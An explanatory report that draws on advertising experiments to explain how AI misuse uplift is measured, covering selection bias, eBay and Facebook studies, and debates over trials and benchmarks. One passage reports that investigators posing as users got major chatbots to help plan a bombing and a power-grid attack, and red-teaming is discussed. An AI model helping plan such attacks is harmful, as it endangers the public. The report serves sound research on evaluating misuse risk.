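# What Advertising Experiments Teach About Measuring AI Misuse Uplift

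## What it means for an advertisement or an AI model to have an effect

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with access to an AI model and what the same people would achieve with only the tools they'd otherwise use. It can be zero or negative. Uplift studies measure this difference on a particular task, which in research on AI misuse is harmful, or a safe stand-in for a harmful one, in fields such as biology, cyber attack and persuasion. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running such studies, and they describe the results as a growing influence on decisions about releasing and regulating AI.

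Advertisers similarly ask how many sales a campaign caused. Since about 2011, researchers have compared the industry's usual estimates with randomised experiments on the same campaigns, and the estimates have often been badly wrong. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 Facebook campaigns and found that the estimates were off by a factor of three in half of them. The mistake is not specific to advertising, so it also matters for measuring how much AI helps people do harm.

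### Sales that would have happened anyway

The incremental effect of an advertisement is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without it. If a shopper who has already decided to buy a pair of boots searches for the shop's name, clicks the advertisement at the top of the page and buys them, the advertisement's incremental effect is zero, because she would have bought the boots anyway. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) explains that last-touch attribution, a common accounting rule, gives the last advertisement before a purchase full credit for the sale. Under that rule, the whole boot sale would be credited to the advertisement.

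At TikTok, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for advertising meant to bring in new users, in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*. If the accounting system credits a channel with $A$ new users, but an experiment finds that only $L$ of them came because of the channel, then the fraction who would have come anyway is $1 - L/A$. Across several markets, the advertising was consistently credited with more users than experiments showed it had brought in. A company that sets budgets by credited users will therefore overspend on channels that reach people who had already decided to join.

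Someone who completes a harmful task with a chatbot's help, but could have completed it with a search engine, is in the same position as the shopper. In *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (November 2026), Meyer reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. Such a test shows that the chatbots will assist, but a chat transcript alone cannot show whether their assistance added anything. That depends on how good a plan the same investigators could have put together with a search engine.

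### Two outcomes for every person

Statisticians define an effect precisely using potential outcomes. Each person has two: $Y_1$, what happens if the person gets the treatment (the advertisement or the AI), and $Y_0$, what happens if the same person doesn't. The effect on that person is $Y_1 - Y_0$. The boot buyer would buy the boots either way, so the effect is zero. Lewis and colleagues imagine two parallel worlds, identical except that the shopper sees the advertisement in only one of them. We would need to observe both worlds to see the effect on that shopper, but we can only ever observe one.

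Random assignment solves this problem for averages, though not for individuals. Researchers randomly make one group eligible for the treatment and withhold it from the other, called the control arm (or, in advertising, the holdout). In large groups, random assignment evens out everything that might affect the outcome, including things nobody recorded, such as how badly someone wanted the boots. The control arm's average outcome can then stand in for the eligible group's missing average $Y_0$.

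A control group should still have whatever it would have had without the treatment. When a campaign's advertisement wins the auction for a slot on a control user's page, Facebook shows the runner-up instead, because the user would have seen the runner-up if the campaign had never run. The equivalent in an AI study is to let the control group use the internet. OpenAI did this in an early study of 100 people, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. A clean comparison is harder to make now. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, that search engines now have AI built in, so an "internet only" group may get AI help anyway.

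The comparison group can also be limited to the tools available at a fixed date. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 safety policy, quotes a biological and chemical risk threshold that compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021. A model could easily pass that threshold and still add little to what people can now find without it, so readers need to know what the comparison group had in order to interpret an uplift figure.

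Some common measurements do not include $Y_0$. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of test questions or tasks without human participants, so it cannot show how much better a person does with the model than without it. Comparisons between two versions of a model also omit $Y_0$, although OpenAI has sometimes used "uplift" for such comparisons, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The advertising equivalent is a test of two advertisements against each other with no holdout, in which one can do better than the other even if neither increases sales.

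### Selection bias

Most data on advertising and AI come from no experiment. Some people saw the advertisement or used the model, others did not, and nobody drew lots. An observational estimate is an estimate from data of this kind, and the simplest one subtracts the non-users' success rate from the users' rate. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke take that subtraction apart in *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter. Write $D=1$ for users and $D=0$ for non-users, and $E$ for an average:

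$$E[Y \mid D{=}1] - E[Y \mid D{=}0] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid D{=}1]}_{\text{effect on the exposed}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid D{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid D{=}0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

The effect on the exposed is the average effect among those who saw the advertisement or used the AI. Selection bias is the part of the difference between users and non-users that existed before the treatment. The equation is an identity, so it needs no assumptions about behaviour. We derive it by subtracting and then adding back the rate that users would have had without the treatment.

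A hypothetical example shows how much the second term can matter. Two hundred people, half of them motivated and half casual, attempt a task, and each decides whether to use AI.

| Group | People | Choose AI | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 100 | 80 | 30% | 36% |
| Casual | 100 | 20 | 5% | 6% |

Of the 100 users, about 29 motivated people and one casual person succeed, or 30%. Of the 100 non-users, six motivated and four casual people succeed, or 10%. Users succeed three times as often, but most of that difference is selection bias. Because most users are motivated, 25% of them would have succeeded without AI. The effect on the exposed is therefore 5 points (30 minus 25), and the selection bias is 15 points (25 minus 10), three quarters of the 20-point gap.

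Selection bias can also be negative. Angrist and Pischke give the example of a US health survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79 and everyone else 2.07. Ill people are more likely to go to hospital, so the gap doesn't show that hospitals make people ill. AI could produce the same pattern if the people who use it are mainly those who cannot manage alone. If the choices in the invented example are swapped, so that 20 motivated and 80 casual people use AI, users succeed 12% of the time and non-users 25%. AI then appears to harm performance, although it raises the chances of every person in the table.

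In advertising, the bias usually inflates the estimated effect, for reasons Gordon and colleagues explain in their 2018 paper. People who spend more time online see more advertisements and also do more of their shopping online. The platform learns which users tend to buy and favours them, and advertisers bid more for likely customers. In AI misuse, motivation could bias estimates in the same way as time online, since someone set on a task will probably try every tool available. The platform's targeting has no obvious counterpart, because AI companies do not steer their models toward likely offenders. Refusals and account bans should bias estimates downward.

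### The offer and the use

Suppose researchers now assign the 200 people at random, and everyone in the AI arm uses the model. The AI arm succeeds 21% of the time and the control arm 17.5%. This 3.5-point gap is smaller than the 5-point effect on the exposed, but both figures are correct. The trial gives motivated and casual people equal weight, whereas the people who chose to use AI were mostly motivated and had more to gain from it.

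Trials rarely get everyone to use the treatment. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 Facebook advertising experiments, and in the median experiment 77% of the users eligible for a campaign saw it at least once. The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone offered the treatment with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. If the researchers in the invented example only offer AI, and people take it up as they did before, the offered group succeeds 20% of the time and the control arm 17.5%, an intention-to-treat effect of 2.5 points. Because half of the offered group used the model, dividing 2.5 by 0.5 gives the 5-point effect on those exposed. Facebook's researchers make the same conversion.

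The division works only if the offer itself does not affect the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for Facebook users, who do not know which arm they are in. But participants in an uplift study can see whether they have a chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues report that hiding this is often infeasible. Participants assigned to the arm without AI may try less hard.

A different problem, interference, occurs when one person's treatment changes another's outcome or when the treatment reaches the control arm. Facebook can withhold an advertisement from a logged-in user on every device, but a control participant in an uplift study can go home and open a commercial chatbot. If a fifth of each type of person in the invented control arm did so, the control rate would rise from 17.5% to 18.2%, and the measured gap would shrink from 3.5 points to 2.8.

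Lewis and colleagues explain that an experiment cannot measure an advertisement's effect on only the people who clicked. Nobody in the holdout had the chance to click, so researchers cannot identify who would have. Researchers likewise cannot measure a model's effect on the participants who prompted it skilfully by comparing them with the whole control arm. Some people in the control arm would have prompted just as well, but nobody knows which ones.

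### Differences and ratios

The risk difference is 21% minus 17.5%, or 3.5 percentage points. The risk ratio is 21% divided by 17.5%, or 1.2. Advertisers usually report lift, which is the effect on the exposed as a percentage of the rate those people would have had without exposure. Here, lift is 5 divided by 25, or 20%.

An effect can sound large or small depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. *Close Enough?* reports a median effect on the exposed of 0.0002 for outcomes at the last stage of the path to a sale, mostly purchases. That is two extra conversions for every 10,000 people who saw the campaign, while the median lift was 5%. Ratios make it easier to compare campaigns with different starting rates, but they can make small discrepancies look enormous when the starting rate is low. A risk ratio of 2 can describe a rise from one in a million to two in a million,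 or from one in ten to two in ten. For misuse, the difference is often more useful, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of additional successes.

### Where the comparison holds and where it is loose

Both fields build on the potential-outcomes framework. Gordon's team uses its notation, and Paskov and colleagues name it as the basis of uplift studies. The shared word "uplift" is a less reliable guide, because marketers use "uplift modelling" to mean predicting which customers will respond to an offer. The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats that usage as unrelated to the one in AI safety. The row-by-row matching below is an inference from the shared mathematics, and researchers in both fields appear not to have made this comparison themselves.

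| Advertising | AI misuse |
|---|---|
| Eligibility to see the campaign | Offer of AI access |
| Exposure to the advertisement | Actual use of that access |
| Purchase | Completed task |
| Unprompted purchase | Success with the internet alone |
| Holdout, which sees the runner-up advertisement | Control arm, which keeps its ordinary tools |
| Sale credited to the last click | Success credited to the chatbot in the transcript |

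The purchase row is the loosest comparison. Sales are common and lawful, and an advertiser can count them in both arms with a piece of code on the order page. Real misuse is rare, and the people who attempt it hide it, so researchers count successes on stand-in tasks and recruit students or professionals whose motives differ from a real attacker's. Their samples are also far smaller, with a median of 110 people in the studies Paskov's team discussed, against about seven million in the Facebook experiments. One interviewee, who worked on a cybersecurity study, said that if the laboratory is unrealistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

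A purchase is also a single event, whereas a harmful task may have many steps and no agreed point at which it is complete. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined and hard to measure for reasons like this, and recommends using several measures of success along the way. Someone who completes nine of ten steps with AI and only five without it has benefited from AI, but a count of completed tasks would show no gain.

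## How far observational estimates of advertising missed the experimental results

Advertising researchers can measure selection bias directly, because one campaign can supply both an experiment and ordinary exposure data. They first estimate the ad's effect using the control arm, then estimate it again from the exposure data alone, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. If the two estimates differ by more than chance can explain, the observational method has failed to recover the effect.

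### Activity bias

Randall Lewis, Justin Rao and David Reiley made the first comparison of observational and experimental estimates for online advertising in 2011. In their experiment, an advertisement for a brand increased the number of people searching for related keywords by 5.4%, according to *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014). Regressions on observational data put the increase between 871% and 1,198%.

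Lewis, Rao and Reiley attributed the error to what they called activity bias. People who are online on a given day see more advertisements, run more searches and buy more things online than people who are not. The unexposed group therefore includes many people who were doing little online, so the exposed group would search and buy more even if the advertisement had no effect. The 2011 figures are probably an extreme case. As Gordon and colleagues explain in *Close Enough?*, the advertisement had reached 95% of US traffic, so the researchers had to use people in other countries as their unexposed group.

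Activity bias does so much damage because advertising effects are small compared with the ordinary variation in what people spend. The same three economists, Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, describe a typical retail campaign using figures from experiments at Yahoo. Customers spend $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, and a successful campaign adds 35 cents. Suppose that the people who saw the advertisement would have spent a dollar more than everyone else anyway. That is a tiny difference next to a $75 standard deviation, but it would turn the true 35 cents into an estimate of $1.35. A larger sample would only make the wrong figure look more precise. (Noise on this scale is also why even a clean experiment can need more than a million people.)

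### What eBay lost when it stopped advertising

People who search for "ebay shoes" are probably trying to reach eBay. In 2012 eBay was paying for advertisements on searches like this, although the results page also had an unpaid link to its site. Blake and colleagues, at eBay's research laboratory, wanted to know what would happen if the company stopped buying these advertisements.

In March 2012 eBay stopped advertising on searches that included its own name on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine, but kept those ads running on Google. People clicked on the unpaid links instead. A simple before-and-after comparison suggested that eBay had lost 5.6% of its clicks from Microsoft's engine, but most of that fall was seasonal. After using traffic from Google to correct for the season, the researchers found that eBay had kept 99.5% of the clicks. A later test in Germany, where eBay switched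 off the same kind of advertising in half of the 16 states, found no measurable effect on sales.

Searches that don't name the company are a harder test, because a person looking for "used gibson les paul" may have no particular shop in mind. eBay was bidding on more than 100 million such keywords and combinations. For 60 days, it stopped bidding on all of them at Google in 68 of the 210 media markets in the United States. The sales that eBay's accounting system credited to the advertising fell by more than 72% there, but total sales hardly changed. The best estimate was that the advertising added 0.66% to sales, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

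Blake and colleagues then calculated the return on investment in the usual way, by regressing sales on advertising spending, and compared it with the experimental result. The last column below shows each return as the revenue generated per dollar of advertising.

| Method | Return on investment | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of sales on spending | 4,173% | $42.73 |
| The same, with controls for region and date | 1,632% | $17.32 |
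| Experiment | −63% | $0.37 |

eBay kept its real accounts confidential, so the researchers used public estimates of its revenue and spending. The exact loss of 63% depends on those estimates, but the gap between the methods does not, since any error in them would scale the last column by the same factor.

The experiment could not distinguish the sales effect from zero, but it did show that the advertising lost money. The 95% interval for the return ran from −124% to −3%. Based on the public figures, advertising needed to raise sales by about 1.8% to pay for itself, and the top of the interval for the sales effect was just below that. An experiment can therefore fail to detect an effect and still be precise enough to rule out one large enough to matter.

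The regression failed because advertisers pay for search advertising by the click. When more people in a region want guitars, more of them search and click, so eBay's advertising bill rises along with its sales. In the regression, this looks like spending causing sales. Controls for region and date removed the differences between large and small markets and between busy and quiet weeks, but they could not remove the link between a shopper's intention to buy and their click.

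In the experiment, advertising brought in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. The effect was close to zero among people who had bought three or more times, but these frequent buyers accounted for most of the advertising spending. Even customers who bought more than 50 times a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking a paid link, and eBay paid for each of those clicks. When the advertisements stopped, people reached the site by other routes. A 1% drop in visits from paid search came with a 0.5% rise in visits from unpaid search and a 0.23% rise in visits from people going straight to the site.

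Researchers at Google had reported that about 89% of paid clicks were incremental. The eBay result is consistent with this, because for searches that didn't name the company, most of the lost paid clicks did not come back through unpaid search. But those clicks had not been producing extra sales, so eBay lost very little by giving them up. Both studies used experiments, and they reached different conclusions about the value of advertising because one measured clicks and the other measured sales.

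The finding has limits. eBay was already famous, and Blake and colleagues accept that a small or new company might get much more from search advertising. They measured only short-term returns. eBay also drew candidate regions at random but then used an algorithm to match test and control regions on sales history, so the assignment was not purely random. These limits do not come close to explaining the difference between the estimates of $42.73 and 37 cents.

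Companies had little help in discovering the error. In 2013 Google advised advertisers to calculate their return by taking the revenue from sales made through its ads, subtracting the cost of the ads, and dividing by that cost. This method treats every sale that followed a click as caused by the click. Blake and colleagues point out that advertising firms, publishers and analytics consultants all benefit when advertising budgets grow.

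### Facebook's records of its own users

A search advertisement appears because of something the shopper typed. Facebook's delivery system also selects who sees an advertisement, and it is designed to show it to people who will buy. In a 2016 white paper, Gordon and colleagues use an invented jewellery campaign to illustrate how this distorts comparisons. In the example, 0.02% of people who never saw the advertisement bought the jewellery, compared with 0.9% of those who saw it without clicking and 2.8% of those who clicked. These differences don't establish that the advertisements work or that clicking drives sales, as the marketing team concludes, because the groups contained different kinds of people. Nearly everyone in the unexposed group was a man, while most of the exposed were women, and members of the loyalty club made up 14.1% of the clickers but only 2.3% of the others. Early campaign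 data had indicated that women were more likely to buy, so the system showed the advertisement mainly to them.

An analyst who knows each person's sex can remove part of this bias by comparing women with women. Much of the measurement industry assumes that enough data of this kind can remove nearly all of it. Gordon and colleagues tested that assumption on 15 Facebook campaigns from 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. They ignored the control arm and used several methods of matching and regression to compare exposed with unexposed users. The estimates were usually too high compared with the experimental results, but some were far too low. An estimate can be too low if, for example, an advertiser asks Facebook to maximise clicks and the people who click most readily are less inclined to buy.

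They also worked out how much better the data would have to be for the observational estimates to match the experiments. For each campaign, they simulated a missing variable just strong enough to make the two agree. For some campaigns, that variable had to explain more than everything they already knew about the users.

*Close Enough?* repeated the exercise with far more data. Gordon and colleagues tried two observational methods on 663 experiments from November 2019 to March 2020, containing about 7.9 billion observations of users. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, number of friends, interests, recent activity and past purchases from the advertiser. They also had Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to buy after seeing the advertisement. Few advertisers or outside measurement firms could get data this detailed.

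Propensity score matching starts with a model that predicts the probability that a given user will see the advertisement. This probability is the propensity score. The researchers sorted users into 100 bands by score and compared exposed with unexposed users inside each band. If two people both had a 70% chance of seeing the advertisement and only one of them saw it, then luck may have decided which one, much as it would in an experiment. The estimated effect on the exposed is the average of the differences within bands, weighted by where the exposed users are:

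$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_{j=1}^{100} \frac{N_{1j}}{N_1}\left(\bar{Y}_{1j} - \bar{Y}_{0j}\right)$$

Here $N_{1j}$ is the number of exposed users in band $j$, $N_1$ is the total number of exposed users, and $\bar{Y}_{1j}$ and $\bar{Y}_{0j}$ are the shares of exposed and unexposed users in that band who bought.

Double machine learning adds a second model, which predicts purchases. In the simplest version, the analyst subtracts each model's prediction from what actually happened, leaving the variation in exposure and buying that the user's characteristics don't explain. If people with more exposure than predicted also buy more than predicted, the analyst attributes the extra buying to the advertisement. Flexible models tend to fit quirks in their training data, so the analyst trains them on one part of the sample and estimates the effect on another.

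Both methods assume that no unrecorded factor influences both who sees the advertisement and who buys. Statisticians call this assumption unconfoundedness, and nobody can verify it from observational data alone. Because the researchers also had experiments, they could see how much the assumption mattered. The table gives the median lift by each method.

| Stage of the path to a sale | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
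|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, mostly purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

At the purchase stage, the median estimate was nearly five times the experimental median with double machine learning and almost thirteen times with matching. The difference from the experimental result was statistically significant for about three quarters of individual outcomes with double machine learning and almost nine in ten with matching.

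Each adjustment method came closer to the experimental result than the plain comparison of exposed and unexposed users in roughly four cases out of five. But neither was reliable, and an advertiser without an experiment could not have known which estimates to trust. Double machine learning was more accurate on average, but it did worse than the plain comparison more often than the other method did.

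### Why 5,000 facts about each user did not help enough

Gordon and colleagues think the data are more at fault than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it has an advertising slot to fill. To reconstruct why a user saw a particular advertisement, an analyst would need to know the chances that the advertisement entered the auction, that it won, and that the user then scrolled far enough to see it. These chances depend on inputs that change from one auction to the next, and platforms typically don't keep them. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant pieces of data, and storing it all would be very expensive.

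The researchers' records of age, activity and interests came from the Sunday before each experiment began. Facebook's prediction of whether the user would buy came from the first auction in which the user was considered for the campaign. Two people might look identical in those records, and a week later one of them might start shopping for a sofa. The delivery system can respond by showing her more furniture advertisements, and she may well buy a sofa whether or not she sees them. She still looks just like the other person in the researchers' data, so her purchase counts as evidence that the advertisements worked.

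This explanation is plausible, but the 663 experiments don't prove it, because nobody reran the analysis with the missing auction data. A 2021 paper by Tunuguntla, which Gordon and colleagues cite, offers some support. Tunuguntla built a bidding system to record every bid and then recovered an experimental result from observational data, though the system was much simpler than Facebook's.

### Objections to the comparison

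Some of the apparent error is noise in the experiments. About a quarter of them had less than a 50% chance of detecting a lift of 10%. Percentage errors also exaggerate small misses when the true lift is close to zero. But the errors are also large in absolute terms. At the purchase stage, the median gap between the double machine learning estimate and the experimental result was 57 percentage points, while the median lift was 5%.

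The experiments also came only from advertisers who had chosen to run them, with at least a million users in each test group. Advertisers who never experiment probably differ in several ways, and Gordon and colleagues warn against generalising to them. Dividing other estimates by five would therefore not reliably correct them. Two of the researchers worked at Facebook for three hours a week to get access to the data, and the third was a full employee. A company that sells advertising has little reason to publish evidence that standard methods exaggerate advertising's effects, although the result does make Facebook's own experiments look better than the work of outside measurement firms.

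The methods' errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and smaller when few people in the control arm bought anything. The decomposition of the difference between users and non-users explains why. Selection bias can't inflate an estimate by more than the rate at which exposed people would have bought anyway, so if that rate is almost zero, there is little to correct. Even in these cases, the average percentage error remained high.

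The same arithmetic applies to AI misuse, though this is an inference from the advertising results. Records of who succeeded with AI should mislead least on tasks that almost nobody can do without it, provided that AI makes a real difference to them. Usage records cannot identify these tasks, so researchers first need other evidence that almost nobody can do the task without AI.

Observational methods have a better record in some other fields. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde compared them with an experiment on a job-training programme and found that many failed to reproduce its result. Nearly three decades later, as Gordon and colleagues recount, Guido Imbens applied improved methods to the same data and succeeded. The job-training problem was easier in one respect. Analysts had to adjust for differences between trainees and a sample of the general population, but no algorithm had selected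 the trainees using continually updated forecasts of their earnings. Later analysts also knew the experimental result, published in 1986, while most users of these methods have no such result to compare against.

A biased estimate may still lead to the right decision. An advertiser who only wants to know whether a campaign cleared some threshold can tolerate a lot of error if the campaign is far above or below it. In later work on Meta's experiments, last-click attribution (last-touch attribution that counts only clicked advertisements) led to a different decision from the experiment in only 12–20% of campaigns. This result is less reassuring when the size of the effect matters, as it does when estimating how many additional people could complete a harmful task.

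### Using experiments to correct routine estimates

Companies can't run an experiment on every campaign, since each control arm means withholding advertisements from potential customers. Some have therefore started running a limited number of experiments and using them to correct the daily figures from their accounting systems.

In June 2026, Li and colleagues described a TikTok system meant to correct for what they call cannibalisation, the gap between the number of users credited to advertising and the number it brought in. In the eight comparisons the paper reports in detail, ordinary attribution overstated the number of users the advertising brought in by 179% to 334%, which means 64% to 77% of the credited users would have joined without it.

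The correction begins with experiments on whole advertising channels. A fairly simple statistical model relates the gain in users measured in these experiments to things TikTok can observe every day, such as the season, the state of the market and signs of how fast the app is growing by itself. The model then estimates the gain for days and channels without an experiment. A second step divides each channel's correction among individual campaigns. Li and colleagues tested the system only on experiments run after it was fitted, so it could not repeat results from the data used to fit it. Across 18 rounds of experiments, it reduced the error by 91%. In the eight detailed comparisons, its estimates were between 7% too low and 10% too high, while those of a machine-learning model without the experimental correction ranged from 75% too low to 58% too high.

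After TikTok introduced the system and adjusted its budgets accordingly, the share of credited users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The figures for individual campaigns are also less reliable than those for channels, because the second step only divides a total among them and no experiment has measured each campaign's effect.

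In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023, revised April 2026) treat each past experiment as a single data point. They train a model to predict the incremental effect per dollar that each experiment measured, using facts an advertiser would have even without a control arm, including the budget, the industry, the share of eligible people who saw the advertisement and the number of last-click sales. A model trained on enough experiments can then estimate the effect of a campaign that never had one.

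Last-click sales are misleading as a direct measure of a campaign's effect, but they can still help to predict it. Suppose that retailers' last-click figures are usually four times too high and travel companies' figures twice too high. Researchers could then use experiments to learn how much to reduce each figure. The habits that make people click and buy also differ between campaigns, and those differences help to predict the effect even though they would invalidate an ordinary comparison of exposed and unexposed users.

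On 2,226 experiments at Meta, Facebook's parent company, the predictions accounted for 88% of the variation between campaigns that the model had not seen. Last-click sales alone accounted for 19%. The model led to a different decision from the experiment in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with the 12–20% for last-click attribution. Amazon now uses a version of the method, and Meta developed a similar one independently. (Two of the three authors also hold positions at Amazon.)

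The method needs many experiments to train on, and it works best on campaigns that resemble them. It explained only 37% of the variation when trained on 50 experiments, and 72% when trained on 400. When Gordon and colleagues removed all the travel companies from the training data and then predicted results for them, the share of variation explained fell by 25 percentage points. It fell by 21 points when they predicted campaigns from a year that was missing from the training data.

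A similar correction for AI misuse would run into both problems, because misuse researchers do not have hundreds of trials to learn from and AI models can change a great deal in a year. The more modest version may still be useful. Researchers would run an inexpensive measure, such as a benchmark, alongside each trial that has a control arm, and record how far apart the two results are.

### The condition that produces the error

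Observational estimates of advertising are badly wrong when the person or system that determines who is exposed to an ad can predict the outcome from information the analyst doesn't have. Someone who searches for "ebay shoes" already intends to visit eBay, and her click puts her in the exposed group. Facebook's delivery system predicts what each user will do and selects those likely to respond. Blake and colleagues contrast this with an advertisement in a printed newspaper, whose cost does not depend on how readers respond.

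More data help only if they include the information the predictor used. Adjusting for 5,000 facts about each user could therefore leave most of the error in place. Random assignment removes the bias because it doesn't depend on anything about the user. With AI misuse, people usually assign themselves the treatment by deciding whether to open a chatbot. They know how determined they are, how much they already understand and what else they have tried, and a log of their conversations will show only part of this.

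## Three views on how to measure misuse uplift

Researchers cannot tell from usage records how much AI helps people do harm, so they need other evidence, and they disagree about what it should be. Some want to base judgements of risk on randomised trials. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory thinks that trials of a feasible size should describe how AI changes people's work rather than test a hypothesis. Others think volunteers are the wrong people to study, and would instead study experts and estimate the most a model could help a determined attacker. Each position resembles a finding from advertising research, but none of these researchers draws on advertising experiments, so the parallels are this report's inferences.

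### Trials as the anchor

Companies could once use benchmarks to rule out some dangers. If a model answered biology questions worse than experts did, it was unlikely to give a novice expert-level help. In early 2025, models began to outscore experts on these tests. A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because it doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory. Righetti, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that benchmarks now need to be checked with randomised trials.

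Wet-lab trials, in which participants do physical laboratory work, take too long to run on every model before its release. Righetti helped run one with 153 novices that lasted eight weeks, and AI companies released four new frontier models in that time. A company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year. Companies would still run benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks.

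The proposal applies only to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial reveals a problem with a model on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. The company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Paskov and colleagues also object that most evaluations compare AI systems with each other and leave out the person using them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, does involve people, but it usually lacks the controls needed to estimate an effect. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, develop this point in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A red team can prove that a model is able to give dangerous help,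 but not that non-experts in general do better with the model than with public tools.

Gupta's team also wants researchers to decide in advance who counts as a non-expert, which tasks are in scope and how large an improvement would matter. Otherwise they could choose the threshold after seeing the result.

Even so, one of the team's measures lacks a proper control. Some participants write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. Nobody revises a plan without the model, so the measured gain includes any improvement that would have come from a second day of work alone.

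The advertising parallel is the Facebook research, in which Gordon and colleagues compared routine estimates with experiments on the same campaigns. The parallel is imperfect because both of their methods estimated the same effect, while a benchmark doesn't estimate uplift. Any gap between their methods beyond chance was therefore an error, but a model can score highly on a benchmark and help novices very little without either measurement being wrong.

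Righetti's proposal is closer to TikTok's practice of using occasional experiments to correct its daily figures. This kind of correction needs many experiments. At two trials a year, it would take 25 years to collect 50, and 50 were too few for accurate predictions at Meta. Covering several models and tasks in each trial would help. For now, though, trials are more likely to show that a benchmark is misleading than to provide a formula for correcting it.

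### Description over power

The Los Alamos view came out of a pilot study of ten employees, all new to laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim to describe rather than to achieve statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. They call this "description over power". They argue that a formal test does not make sense because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is too hard to measure. Regulators and developers also need to know where in a task AI helps and where it gets in the way, so that they can put safeguards in the right place, rather than one unambiguous answer for a single go/no-go decision, which they do not currently face.

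For example, while the researchers were preparing the pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Counting completed tasks would have revealed at most a failed task. By watching, the researchers learned that novices struggle when they need instructions for a specific machine, and that developers might reduce misuse by having models refuse to give such instructions.

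Romero-Severson and colleagues would therefore divide a task into stages and let every participant attempt each one, even those who failed an earlier stage. Observers would record whether participants succeeded and the number and type of mistakes they made. These observations would count as much as the numerical results.

The group does not claim that small studies are good enough. As a rule of thumb, it says the number of people in the AI arm should be at least one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so even a 1% success rate matters, and the AI arm should have at least 100 people. This is a modest standard, because if 1% of people succeed, a group of 100 still has a 37% chance of containing no successes.

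In the longer run, the Los Alamos researchers want one or more large studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to find the moments at which AI makes a difference. Developers could then build better benchmarks from those moments and test every new model on them. Righetti would instead use trials to check existing benchmarks.

The two approaches can share data. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back through the chat transcripts from the trial Righetti helped run, looking for places where the models had given bad advice.

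Some advertising researchers are also pessimistic about precision. Lewis and Rao titled a 2013 draft of their research *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*. Most of their 25 experiments reached millions of customers. Yet in the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment is more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could run from losing half the money to making a 50% profit.

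The reasons for pessimism differ, however. Lewis and Rao had enormous samples but were looking for tiny effects, because a very small increase in sales can make a campaign profitable. Uplift researchers have tiny samples, but they can watch a participant work and read every message to the model, which gives them evidence that advertisers mostly lack.

Description is a weak substitute for measurement. People with only the internet also get confused by equipment, so we can't tell from a record of the AI arm's mistakes which ones AI caused. The Los Alamos pilot kept a control arm, which helps, but five people per arm are too few to estimate how often anything happens. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes almost the opposite view. It sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. But it emphasizes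 the size of an effect and its uncertainty more than a yes-or-no verdict, so the two views disagree less than they first seem to.

### Experts and worst cases

Critics of novice trials point to past attackers who had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. The FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

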